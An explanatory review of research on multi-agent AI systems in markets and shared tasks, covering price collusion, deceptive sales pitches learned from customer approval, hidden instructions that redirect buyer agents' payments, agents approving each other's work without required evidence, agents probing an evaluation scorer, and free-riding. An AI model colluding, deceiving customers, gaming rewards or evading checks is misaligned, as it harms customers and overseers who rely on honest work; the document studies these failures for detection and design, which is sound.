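Most of these experiments involve two sellers running the same software. Real markets usually have more sellers and more variety among them, which should make collusion harder, so the experiments may overstate the risk. Keppo and colleagues tested this by changing one condition at a time. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the sellers are DeepSeek-R1 agents with the long horizon.

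| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Two, one caring only about the present | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One, against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One, against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Most kinds of variety among the sellers reduced prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model (32 billion parameters) set a high price, and the smaller one (14 billion) followed. Three sellers took longer to coordinate than two but then charged even more, 36 percent above the competitive price compared with 22 percent for two sellers. These markups are hard to compare because the competitive price usually falls as sellers join. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the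 competitive price with two sellers and 54 percent above it with four. Five sellers failed to sustain collusion during the experiment, though they might have managed it with more time.

Lee's results are less reassuring about whether having more sellers prevents collusion. Lee tested markets of four sellers over 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of models. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an index of 0.79, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.72. Four DeepSeek agents reached only 0.24, which fits the weak collusion that Keppo and colleagues found among four agents from the same developer. Four copies of GPT-5 nano scored no higher than competitive sellers would, but customers did not benefit because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so larger models may behave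 differently. Still, a platform can't assume that four sellers are enough to prevent collusion.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion either. Overall, Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and gave the others a high price to follow. Markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

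In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. This looks more like price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others price just below it, than like the strict punishment described above. An operator who penalised the most expensive seller would therefore be penalising Gemini, which profits less from the arrangement than any seller except GPT.

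Bichler and colleagues found a related pattern when they mixed two ways of deploying a model. One agent set a high price, its rival learned to charge slightly less, and the first agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both sellers could stay above cost even though prices kept moving, so an operator who looks only for stable, identical prices would miss the pattern.

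Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software was not necessarily based on language models, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the experiments as artificial.

### Dividing up the market

Sellers can also collude by dividing products between them. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Lin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents control of two firms in such a market. Both firms could make the same two products, but each could make a different one more cheaply. According to Lee, each firm stopped making the product its rival made more cheaply, without exchanging a message, which left each as the only supplier of one product.

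Some specialisation is healthy, because a competitive market also shifts production towards whoever can do it cheaply. It is more suspicious when a firm stops selling a product that it could still sell at a profit. On an agent platform, two agents that used to bid for the same jobs might stop competing, each staying out of the other's category even when prices there rise.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and found broadly similar collusion whether the two firms used the same model or different ones. Forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion when setting prices. An operator can easily include such an instruction, but shouldn't rely on it to prevent collusion.

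An operator can learn more about price collusion from how sellers respond to a price cut than from the price level alone. Competitive sellers also match cuts, so a stronger sign of collusion is that they all raise their prices again afterwards with no change in costs. The operator could test for this by running a seller that briefly cuts its price and watching the others. But a lack of punishment doesn't rule out collusion, since Gemini mostly ignored undercutting in Lee's markets and prices there were still high. The operator could also use regret tests, which measure how much more a seller could have earned by pricing differently. Waiting for a regulator may not help, because competition law generally requires an agreement and these agents never made one.

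### Winning customers with false claims

When a buyer can't check a claim, a seller may gain from making it up. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers would also make it less truthful. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news stories.

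In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In the second, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. The researchers then compared the trained model with the original on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to find claims that misrepresented the product description.

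Neither method rewarded truth. In one example, the product was a case for a watch, and its description didn't mention silicone. The original model made no claim about the material, but the model trained with text feedback advertised "soft and flexible silicone", even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

In the best-known results, 6.3 percent more sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales and engagement figures are how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50 percent in head-to-head choices against the original model. The increases in deceptive marketing and disinformation are relative to low starting rates.

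| Task and model | Training method | Win margin (points) | False content before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
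| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The headline sales result combines figures from two training methods, 6.3 from rejection fine-tuning and 14.0 from text feedback. The 14.0 is the relative percentage increase in misleading pitches, which rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more per 1,024. That increase of 0.32 points is smaller than the standard deviation across GPT-4o's three checks of the original model's pitches (0.45 points), so it is weak evidence by itself. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, because false posts rose from about 17 to 49 per 1,024 and repeated checks barely differed.

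Deception and success did not always rise together. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold barely more, while Llama gained engagement and spread less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task did not. These results suggest that training for approval can increase deception, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model, task and audience.

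El and Zou found a similar result with real people, which partly addresses the concern that simulated customers are easier to please. They showed people pairs of product descriptions from Llama, and participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. But participants only judged which description made them more likely to buy, and didn't use the product afterwards. Customers who discover that the case isn't silicone may return it or leave a bad review, which would make deception less profitable over time.

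A platform could detect the problem by checking a sample of pitches against the sellers' own product data before and after each update. The sample has to be large because false claims start out rare. With a few hundred pitches, a change from 2 to 3 percent could easily be chance. A cruder warning would be sales rising along with returns and complaints.

When the customer is also an AI agent, a seller's gain from deception depends partly on how easily that agent is fooled. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which some sellers add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest seller. Sellers therefore have a stronger incentive to deceive on platforms where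 buyers use weaker models.

### Answering first instead of offering more

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed the marketplace to cover a whole purchase. Assistant agents act for customers who want something specific, such as a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. These agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay. Service agents respond on behalf of the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and a second dataset covers building contractors. A customer gains only if the purchase includes everything requested, and gains more at a lower price.

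Depending on the model and the type of business, the assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

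A business's place in the search results mattered much less than its speed. When three identical businesses appeared in different orders, the leading models chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B preferred the one listed third. Assistants that look fair in a test of search rankings may therefore still strongly favour fast sellers.

Even the mildest bias could change what businesses invest in. Suppose an order earns a business 10 dollars. At GPT-4.1's selection rates, arriving first instead of third raises the expected profit per request from 1.33 to 6 dollars, so the business could profitably spend up to 4.67 dollars per request on speed. Improving the food would bring in little if a faster rival had already closed the sale. This shift toward speed is a prediction, though, because the businesses in the experiment didn't adapt to past results.

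Taking the first offer saves time and does no harm when all offers are equally good, but customers lose out when better offers arrive later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why customers did worse when their assistants had more options. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to restaurant customers by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses anyway, so poor choices of whom to contact may explain much of the loss.

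An operator can look for the bias toward early proposals by recording how often the first, second and third proposals win. Early proposals might also win because faster businesses are better, so a cleaner test is to shuffle the order in which proposals reach the assistant. If the winner changes with the order while prices and services stay the same, the platform is rewarding speed.

### Speculators that create bubbles

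In financial markets, traders with private information face a problem similar to that of sellers setting prices. Their trades move the price and so reveal what they know. If they all trade aggressively, the price soon reflects the information, and they earn less as a group than they would by trading cautiously.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market with Q-learning programs as the informed traders. The programs could not communicate, but they often earned more than competitive profits. How they did so depended on the amount of noise, meaning price movement caused by trades that carry no information. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that when there was little noise, the programs learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and provoke the others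 to trade aggressively too. When there was a lot of noise, a few bad results led them to abandon aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At noise levels between these extremes, collusion disappeared.

Collusion made both quiet and noisy markets less liquid and their prices less informative. Checking for punishment would detect it only in the quiet markets, because traders in the noisy ones colluded without punishing anyone, having just stopped trying the more competitive strategy.

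*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, lets the programs plan ahead. It describes how they exploit feedback traders, who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling. After good news, the programs buy together and push the price above the asset's real value. The rise attracts feedback traders, who push it higher. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back. The same can happen in reverse after bad news.

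Colluding to create a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each program has an incentive to abandon the plan. Before then, the others have little means of punishing a program that deviates. The programs still found a workable strategy, which triggered a response when the price crossed certain levels. They settled on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong.

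An operator might see this happening when a price repeatedly overshoots after news and the same informed accounts buy early and sell before the fall. Buying at the same time is not enough evidence, because accounts can do so without a joint plan. For example, the rush into one token on DX Terminal Pro could have come from copies of one model reading similar market data. The profits of the accounts that sell early and the losses of those that follow are better evidence.

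Goldstein argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, isn't aware of being in a laboratory. But the rest of the market is still simulated, and real markets may include traders who would bet against the bubble more effectively. The programs also learned by trial and error in that particular market, whereas a language model with fixed parameters would not. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which simulates markets of language-model traders, reports that changing the traders' prompts changes the outcome, so the results for Q-learning programs may not apply to them.

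The condition that feedback trading be strong is the most useful part for a designer, because a platform can create feedback traders by accident. A list of top gainers, like the one DXAP showed its agents, encourages agents to buy whatever has just gone up, and the speculators in Dou's model exploit that behaviour.

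## How shared tasks and shared resources go wrong

Agents that do not compete for customers can still harm one another if they share a resource or are responsible for the same work. They may use up the resource, leave others to contribute, or approve work that nobody has checked. Unlike colluding sellers, who profit from colluding, agents that drain a shared resource often end up worse off themselves.

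### Draining a shared reserve

A renewable resource, such as a fish stock, regrows at a rate that depends on how much is left. An agent that takes more keeps all of the extra amount, while everyone who uses the resource later shares the loss from slower regrowth.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this problem into GovSim, a test for language models. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. Across this and two similar scenarios, GPT-4o did best of 15 models, sustaining the resource for 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Many of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month.

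Those models are now old, but newer ones fail in a similar way. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests four copies of one model that share an energy reserve, each managing one user's electricity. Every user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night, which leaves the group 11 kWh short in total. Each agent can add part of its user's daytime surplus to the reserve, draw on the reserve, buy from the grid or switch off some demand. Each agent has instructions to keep its own service going and a warning that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group. Agents cannot communicate or see one another's past choices.

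The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and regrows each round by

r × S × (1 − S/60),

where S is the energy in it and r sets the speed. Regrowth is fastest at 30 kWh, the level at which every run starts. In the harshest setting it is 9.17 kWh there. Suppose that the agents draw 11 kWh every night, add nothing, and cause no wear. The reserve falls to 28.2 kWh after one round, regrows slightly less in the next, and runs dry in the tenth. If they drew 9 kWh instead, it would last indefinitely, and the users would give up only 2 of the 40 kWh they need each night.

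The researchers kept demand fixed, varied r, and ran each setting ten times per model, with 24 rounds in each run. They measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it grows fastest, as a fraction of that level.

| Fastest regrowth per round (users are 11 kWh short) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
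| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could make up for what the users lacked and depleted it otherwise. In the harshest setting, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. Slow regrowth did not explain the depletion, since the gaps grew to between 0.63 and 0.72 when the researchers sped up regrowth and raised demand in proportion.

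An operator who checks only whether users are getting their electricity would notice the problem late. In the harshest setting, 93 to 99 percent of the energy users had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run. The requests were an earlier sign. Over the first 12 rounds, while the reserve was still serving almost everyone, requests averaged 4 to 48 percent more than it could ever regrow, depending on the model.

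### Why agents overuse a resource

The remedy for overuse depends on its cause. If agents gain by overusing the resource, the designer has to change the payoffs, for example by charging for withdrawals. If the agents would all gain from holding back but cannot settle how much each should give up, they need a quota or a way to agree on one. If they do not respond to the state of the resource, a charge may have no effect until the designer changes the prompt or the model.

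To see whether the payoffs force depletion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what users who cared only about their own service would do. The result depends on how much weight they give the future. If service in the next round counts for 95 percent as much as service now, selfish users preserve the reserve in every setting. At 90 percent they drain it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce settings, which is close to what the models did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, but self-interest combined with impatience would produce something very like it. (The calculation is approximate, because it considers only users who follow a fixed policy and does not search every possible deviation.)

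Miscoordination is harder to rule out because the agents had no way to make an agreement. In GovSim, communication reduced overuse by 21 percent. Merely watching one another might not help, since agents in Ilami and Heydari's shared-pool game contributed less when they could see more of what their peers did.

Another possible cause is poor planning, which Piatti and colleagues blamed for most of the failures in GovSim. In the energy experiment, more reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap in the harshest setting from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT and Grok did not improve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate. A designer could narrow down the cause by letting one copy of the model decide for all four users. If that copy also drains the reserve, coordination is not the problem.

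### Agents that ignore the stakes

A designer who changes a payoff expects agents to notice. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p, which the players know.

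If players split the target equally, each contributes 20 of their 40 units and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. That average is 36 units at 10 percent risk, so contributing is not worthwhile, but only 4 units at 90 percent, so contributing is much better. The two options are equal at 50 percent. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

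The researchers tested five models in groups of six copies, at 11 risk levels from zero to certainty. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, gave almost everything it had. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect.

| Model | Units contributed per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
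|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

The success rate is a poor measure of how well these groups did. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen3-235B, the model behind the agents on DX Terminal Pro, usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups contributed most of the required amount and still missed the target.

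Contributing the same amount at every positive risk level doesn't prove that an agent ignores the stakes, because a very cautious player might reasonably pay for protection even at 10 percent risk. The payments at zero risk are better evidence, since caution can't justify them. When asked in separate calls which plan paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each risk level, but then contributed the same amount as before. Their behavior therefore wasn't simply a failure to understand the game, and a designer who checks an incentive by asking the model about it could easily be misled.

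Telling the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered had more effect. Adding that sentence to a neutral prompt cut Claude's contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Even with the sentence included, both contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10 percent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent. For the other models, making a penalty nine times as likely might change nothing, so it is worth testing several sizes of an incentive on the actual model before relying on it.

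Fixed habits cause further trouble when different models share a task. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but they left no margin, since each agent contributed exactly its share. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When one round remained and the pool needed exactly one more equal share from each agent, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for Gemini. Groups of Claude agents tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to and could make up for the missing share. An operator who had tested only groups of identical agents would have missed the problem with mixed groups.

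Selection can make the problem worse, as it did in the small pool game at the start. Within any one group, the player that contributes least keeps the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs they had measured to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 percent risk, the selected groups would reach the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if the operator picked one of the five models at random. In a population of 30, where groups formed at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, presumably because a free-rider that causes its own group to fail compares poorly with agents from groups that succeeded. This result is calculated, and a larger population changes more than whom agents compare themselves with, so it does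 not show that ranking agents across groups would be enough to solve the problem.

### Free-riding by reasoning models

An agent free-rides when it benefits from what others contribute but contributes little or nothing itself. More capable models are not always more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to free-ride.

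Seven agents played a larger version of the pool game, each receiving 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so a token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor when all seven shared one pool. Each round, agents also chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The prompt gave them no goal. In the table, the first four models answer directly and the other five are reasoning models.

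| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The clearest case is o1-mini, whose contributions declined over the rounds until they collapsed. Its agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 52 if everyone had contributed fully and 40 if nobody had. One agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents in the declining groups cited the textbook equilibrium more often than agents in the cooperative ones, by 32 percentage points. This comparison covers only the agents' stated reasons, as classified by another model.

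The title overstates the results in the table, which show that reasoning does not guarantee cooperation but do not show that it generally destroys it. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave about half of its tokens whatever happened, which is rigid rather than selfish. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from one run with large swings. In addition, all five reasoning entries are OpenAI models.

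Newer models differ even more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. People average about 37 percent in one-round versions. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. A two-player game is only a rough guide to a pool shared by seven agents, but these results give little support to the idea that better reasoning itself makes models selfish.

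Upgrading models can therefore change how a network behaves even when its incentives stay the same. In this game, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have lowered the cooperation rate from 50.3 to 6.3 percent. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4 percent, so a trend among a developer's small models does not predict how its next large one will behave.

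An agent that has been cooperating may stop when the others can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time up to the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as building trust and then exploiting it. A trial that stops before the agents expect the work to end would not reveal this behavior.

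Some agents also give less when others give more. In the collective-risk game, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five copies of the generous Grok. Claude and Gemini also gave less than their share, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full, which is sensible and harms nobody. But GPT also held back while the pool was still short. To distinguish free-riding from stopping when no more is needed, an operator therefore has to check when contributions fall as well as by how much.

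### Approving each other's work

Developers often have one agent check another's work, which makes the approval a shared responsibility. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game in which that check breaks down. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reuses the game and describes how it works. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each examine a piece of code and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence, and each accepts or rejects the other's result. The rules let an agent accept only if it has seen the other's complete log, a record of every step the other took.

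In Cahyono's version, the log never fits through the channel, because logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and the agents have only two rounds of 200-character messages. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject every time. But an agent earns 10 points for each verdict that correctly judges the other agent's work, and most of the work is correct. *PROVE* (2026), which uses the same game, puts the share at 87 percent. At that rate, an agent that always accepts earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while one that always rejects earns 1.3.

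The agents play many episodes, learn after each whether their verdicts earned the reward, and write private notes to themselves. Cahyono, Shi and colleagues found that agents accepted each other's work without the log in 94 percent of complete runs of the game across 10 models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to relax the rule, and sometimes one of them relaxed it privately. The figure counts runs in which this happened at least once, not the share of work approved unchecked.

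*PROVE* reports that Shi and colleagues found less collusion when they restricted the agents' access to past episodes. This restriction is a problem for an operator who needs agents to remember a long project.

This counts as collusion because both agents collect rewards while defeating the purpose of the check. Unlike colluding sellers, though, neither has to trust or punish the other, because as Cahyono describes the reward, an agent earns it by accepting, whatever its partner does. The agents also have an excuse, since no one could approve anything under the rule as written. The reward conflicts with the designer's instructions, and removing that conflict would make more sense than looking for better-behaved pairs.

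Results alone will not quickly reveal that agents are accepting everything, because most of the work they approve is fine. But if 13 percent of the work is wrong, they approve that 13 percent too. A more direct sign is an approval for which the required evidence never arrived. An operator can count these approvals by comparing each verdict with the messages before it, without having to judge the code.

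In this game, agents learn what earns a reward from the feedback they receive, but agents may also seek out this information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A designer should therefore treat unusual interest in the scoring system as a warning, even if the scores look normal.

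## Choosing a reward rule that makes private and collective gain agree

A designer who wants private and collective gain to agree must first define collective gain. A small example shows how much this definition matters and how the common reward rules compare.

Ten agents each have one job to run, on either server A or server B. A job on server A takes 10 minutes, however many agents use it. Server B slows down as it fills, so a job there takes n minutes when n agents use it. With n agents on B, the ten jobs take a total of n² + 10 × (10 − n) minutes.

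If agents care only about their own costs, nine of them choose B. The tenth is indifferent, since its cost would be 10 on either server. The total cost is therefore 91 or 100. The lowest possible total is 75, with five agents on each server.

### Whose results count

Five agents on B is best only if the designer counts the ten agents equally and counts nobody else. If each job on B also delays an outside customer by 2, and the designer counts that customer, the best number drops to four. In a market, the designer must decide whether to count the agents' balances, their owners' interests or the customers on the other side of each trade. Collusion among sellers, for example, raises their balances at their customers' expense.

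The platform also has its own interest. Suppose it earns a commission of 0.5 on each job on B and nothing on A. Nine agents still choose B, so the platform earns 4.5, whereas it would earn only 2.5 with five agents there. The platform therefore benefits from the crowding that costs users 16 more than necessary. Similarly, an exchange that keeps a fee on every trade earns money when two agents sell a token back and forth, even though the agents gain nothing between them.

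Charging differently can bring the platform's interest closer to its users'. If the platform could set any flat charge for B and keep the money, it would earn the most by charging about 5. About five agents would then join, which is also the best outcome for the group. The same charge serves both because every agent has the same alternative. When users differ in how much they would pay, a platform that maximises its revenue usually charges too much and turns away some users who would have gained from joining.

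Three constraints also limit the designer's choice of reward rule. The budget must balance, which rules out schemes that need an outside subsidy. Participation is voluntary, so agents or their owners will leave if they can do better elsewhere. Agents also have private information, such as how urgent a job is, and may misreport it.

### Four rules for the same choice

| Rule | Charge to an agent on B when n use it | What the designer must know | Result | Typical failure |
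|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Its own cost, n | Each agent's own cost | 9 or 10 on B, total 91 or 100 | Ignores harm to others |
| Equal team reward | A tenth of the total cost | The total cost | 5 on B, total 75, if agents know their own effect | Noise and free-riding |
| Difference reward | Total with the agent minus total without it, 2n − 1 | The total, and what it would be without the agent | 5 on B, total 75 | A wrong estimate of the result without the agent |
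| Toll at the external cost | Its own cost plus the harm to others, n + (n − 1) | B's cost formula and number of users | 5 on B, total 75 | Can keep a few agents in a bad pattern |

Under an equal team reward, an agent that switched from A to become the sixth user of B would raise the total from 75 to 76 and lose 0.1, so it stays on A. The rule requires only one measurement, but each agent has to learn its own small effect on a total that the other nine also change. Suppose the others each pick B with probability 0.6, as they might early in training. Choosing A is then better for the group by 1.8 on average, but the others' choices give the total a standard deviation of 3 to 5. An agent would have to try each server about 40 times to see the difference clearly. If 100 such groups shared one reward based on their combined total, each agent would have to try each server about 4,500 times.

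A large team can also reward agents for doing nothing. If each teammate earns the team a reward 10 percent of the time, an agent with one teammate receives a reward it did not cause 10 percent of the time. With nine teammates, the chance rises to 61 percent. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that this chance approaches certainty as the team grows. The paper treats this as helpful for learning because a useful action becomes more likely to bring a reward, but inaction also becomes more likely to bring one.

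When useful work has a private cost, an equal team reward invites free-riding, as in the pool game. An agent that spends 2 to tidy up server B and saves the group 5 gets back only 0.5. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests it on current models. An agent can take a sure reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a query cost to learn which option would be dangerous for a partner. If it pays, the team succeeds and earns a total of 1, and the experimenter varies the agent's share. At a query cost of 0.10, for example, the agent breaks even with a share of 0.45.

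GPT-5.6 Sol never paid for a query when its share was 0.05 below the break-even point and always paid when it was 0.05 above. An equal split between two agents gives each a share of 0.5, so a model like Sol would stop paying once a query cost more than 0.15, although the pair gains from queries costing up to 0.65. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 percent of the decisions where it lost by doing so, even though it could correctly say which choice earned more. However, the partner in these tests followed a script. When agents played the full game with one another, Fable paid only 5.6 percent of the time at a query cost of 0.15, so a designer should not count on it to help at a loss.

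A difference reward is much less noisy. It is

D_i = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the collective result and G₋ᵢ is what the result would have been without agent i. The agent's choice doesn't affect G₋ᵢ, so anything it does to raise D_i raises G by the same amount. In the server example, the n-th user of B adds n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 to the total cost. The fifth user adds 9, which is less than the 10 it would add on A, while the sixth would add 11. What happens in other groups cancels out, so an agent would need only about 11 tries of each server to see which is better, even with 100 groups.

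The scores do not generally add up to the collective result, which makes them awkward as payments. If two agents each find the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. If a job needs both agents, each receives credit for the whole result, and the designer pays twice what the job is worth. Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed, do add up to the total. In the server example, however, they would charge each user of B exactly n, the same as now, so nine or ten agents would crowd onto B again.

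### Tolls

A toll leaves each agent with its own cost and adds a charge for the harm to others. The n-th user of B slows n − 1 others by 1 each, so the toll is n − 1. The fifth user pays 5 + 4 = 9 and joins, but the sixth would pay 6 + 5 = 11 and stays on A. A flat toll of 4.5 would also produce five users. But if server A improved and cost only 6, the best number on B would be three, and the flat toll would let in just one. The toll of n − 1 would still give the right answer. (A platform that does not know the cost formula can look for the toll by gradual adjustment.)

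For a very large number of small users, the standard toll at load u is u × c′(u), where c′(u) is how fast each user's cost rises with load. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) explains that every equilibrium under this toll minimizes total cost. With ten agents, the formula gives a toll of n instead of n − 1, which leaves the fifth user indifferent. A designer therefore shouldn't apply it unchanged to a small group.

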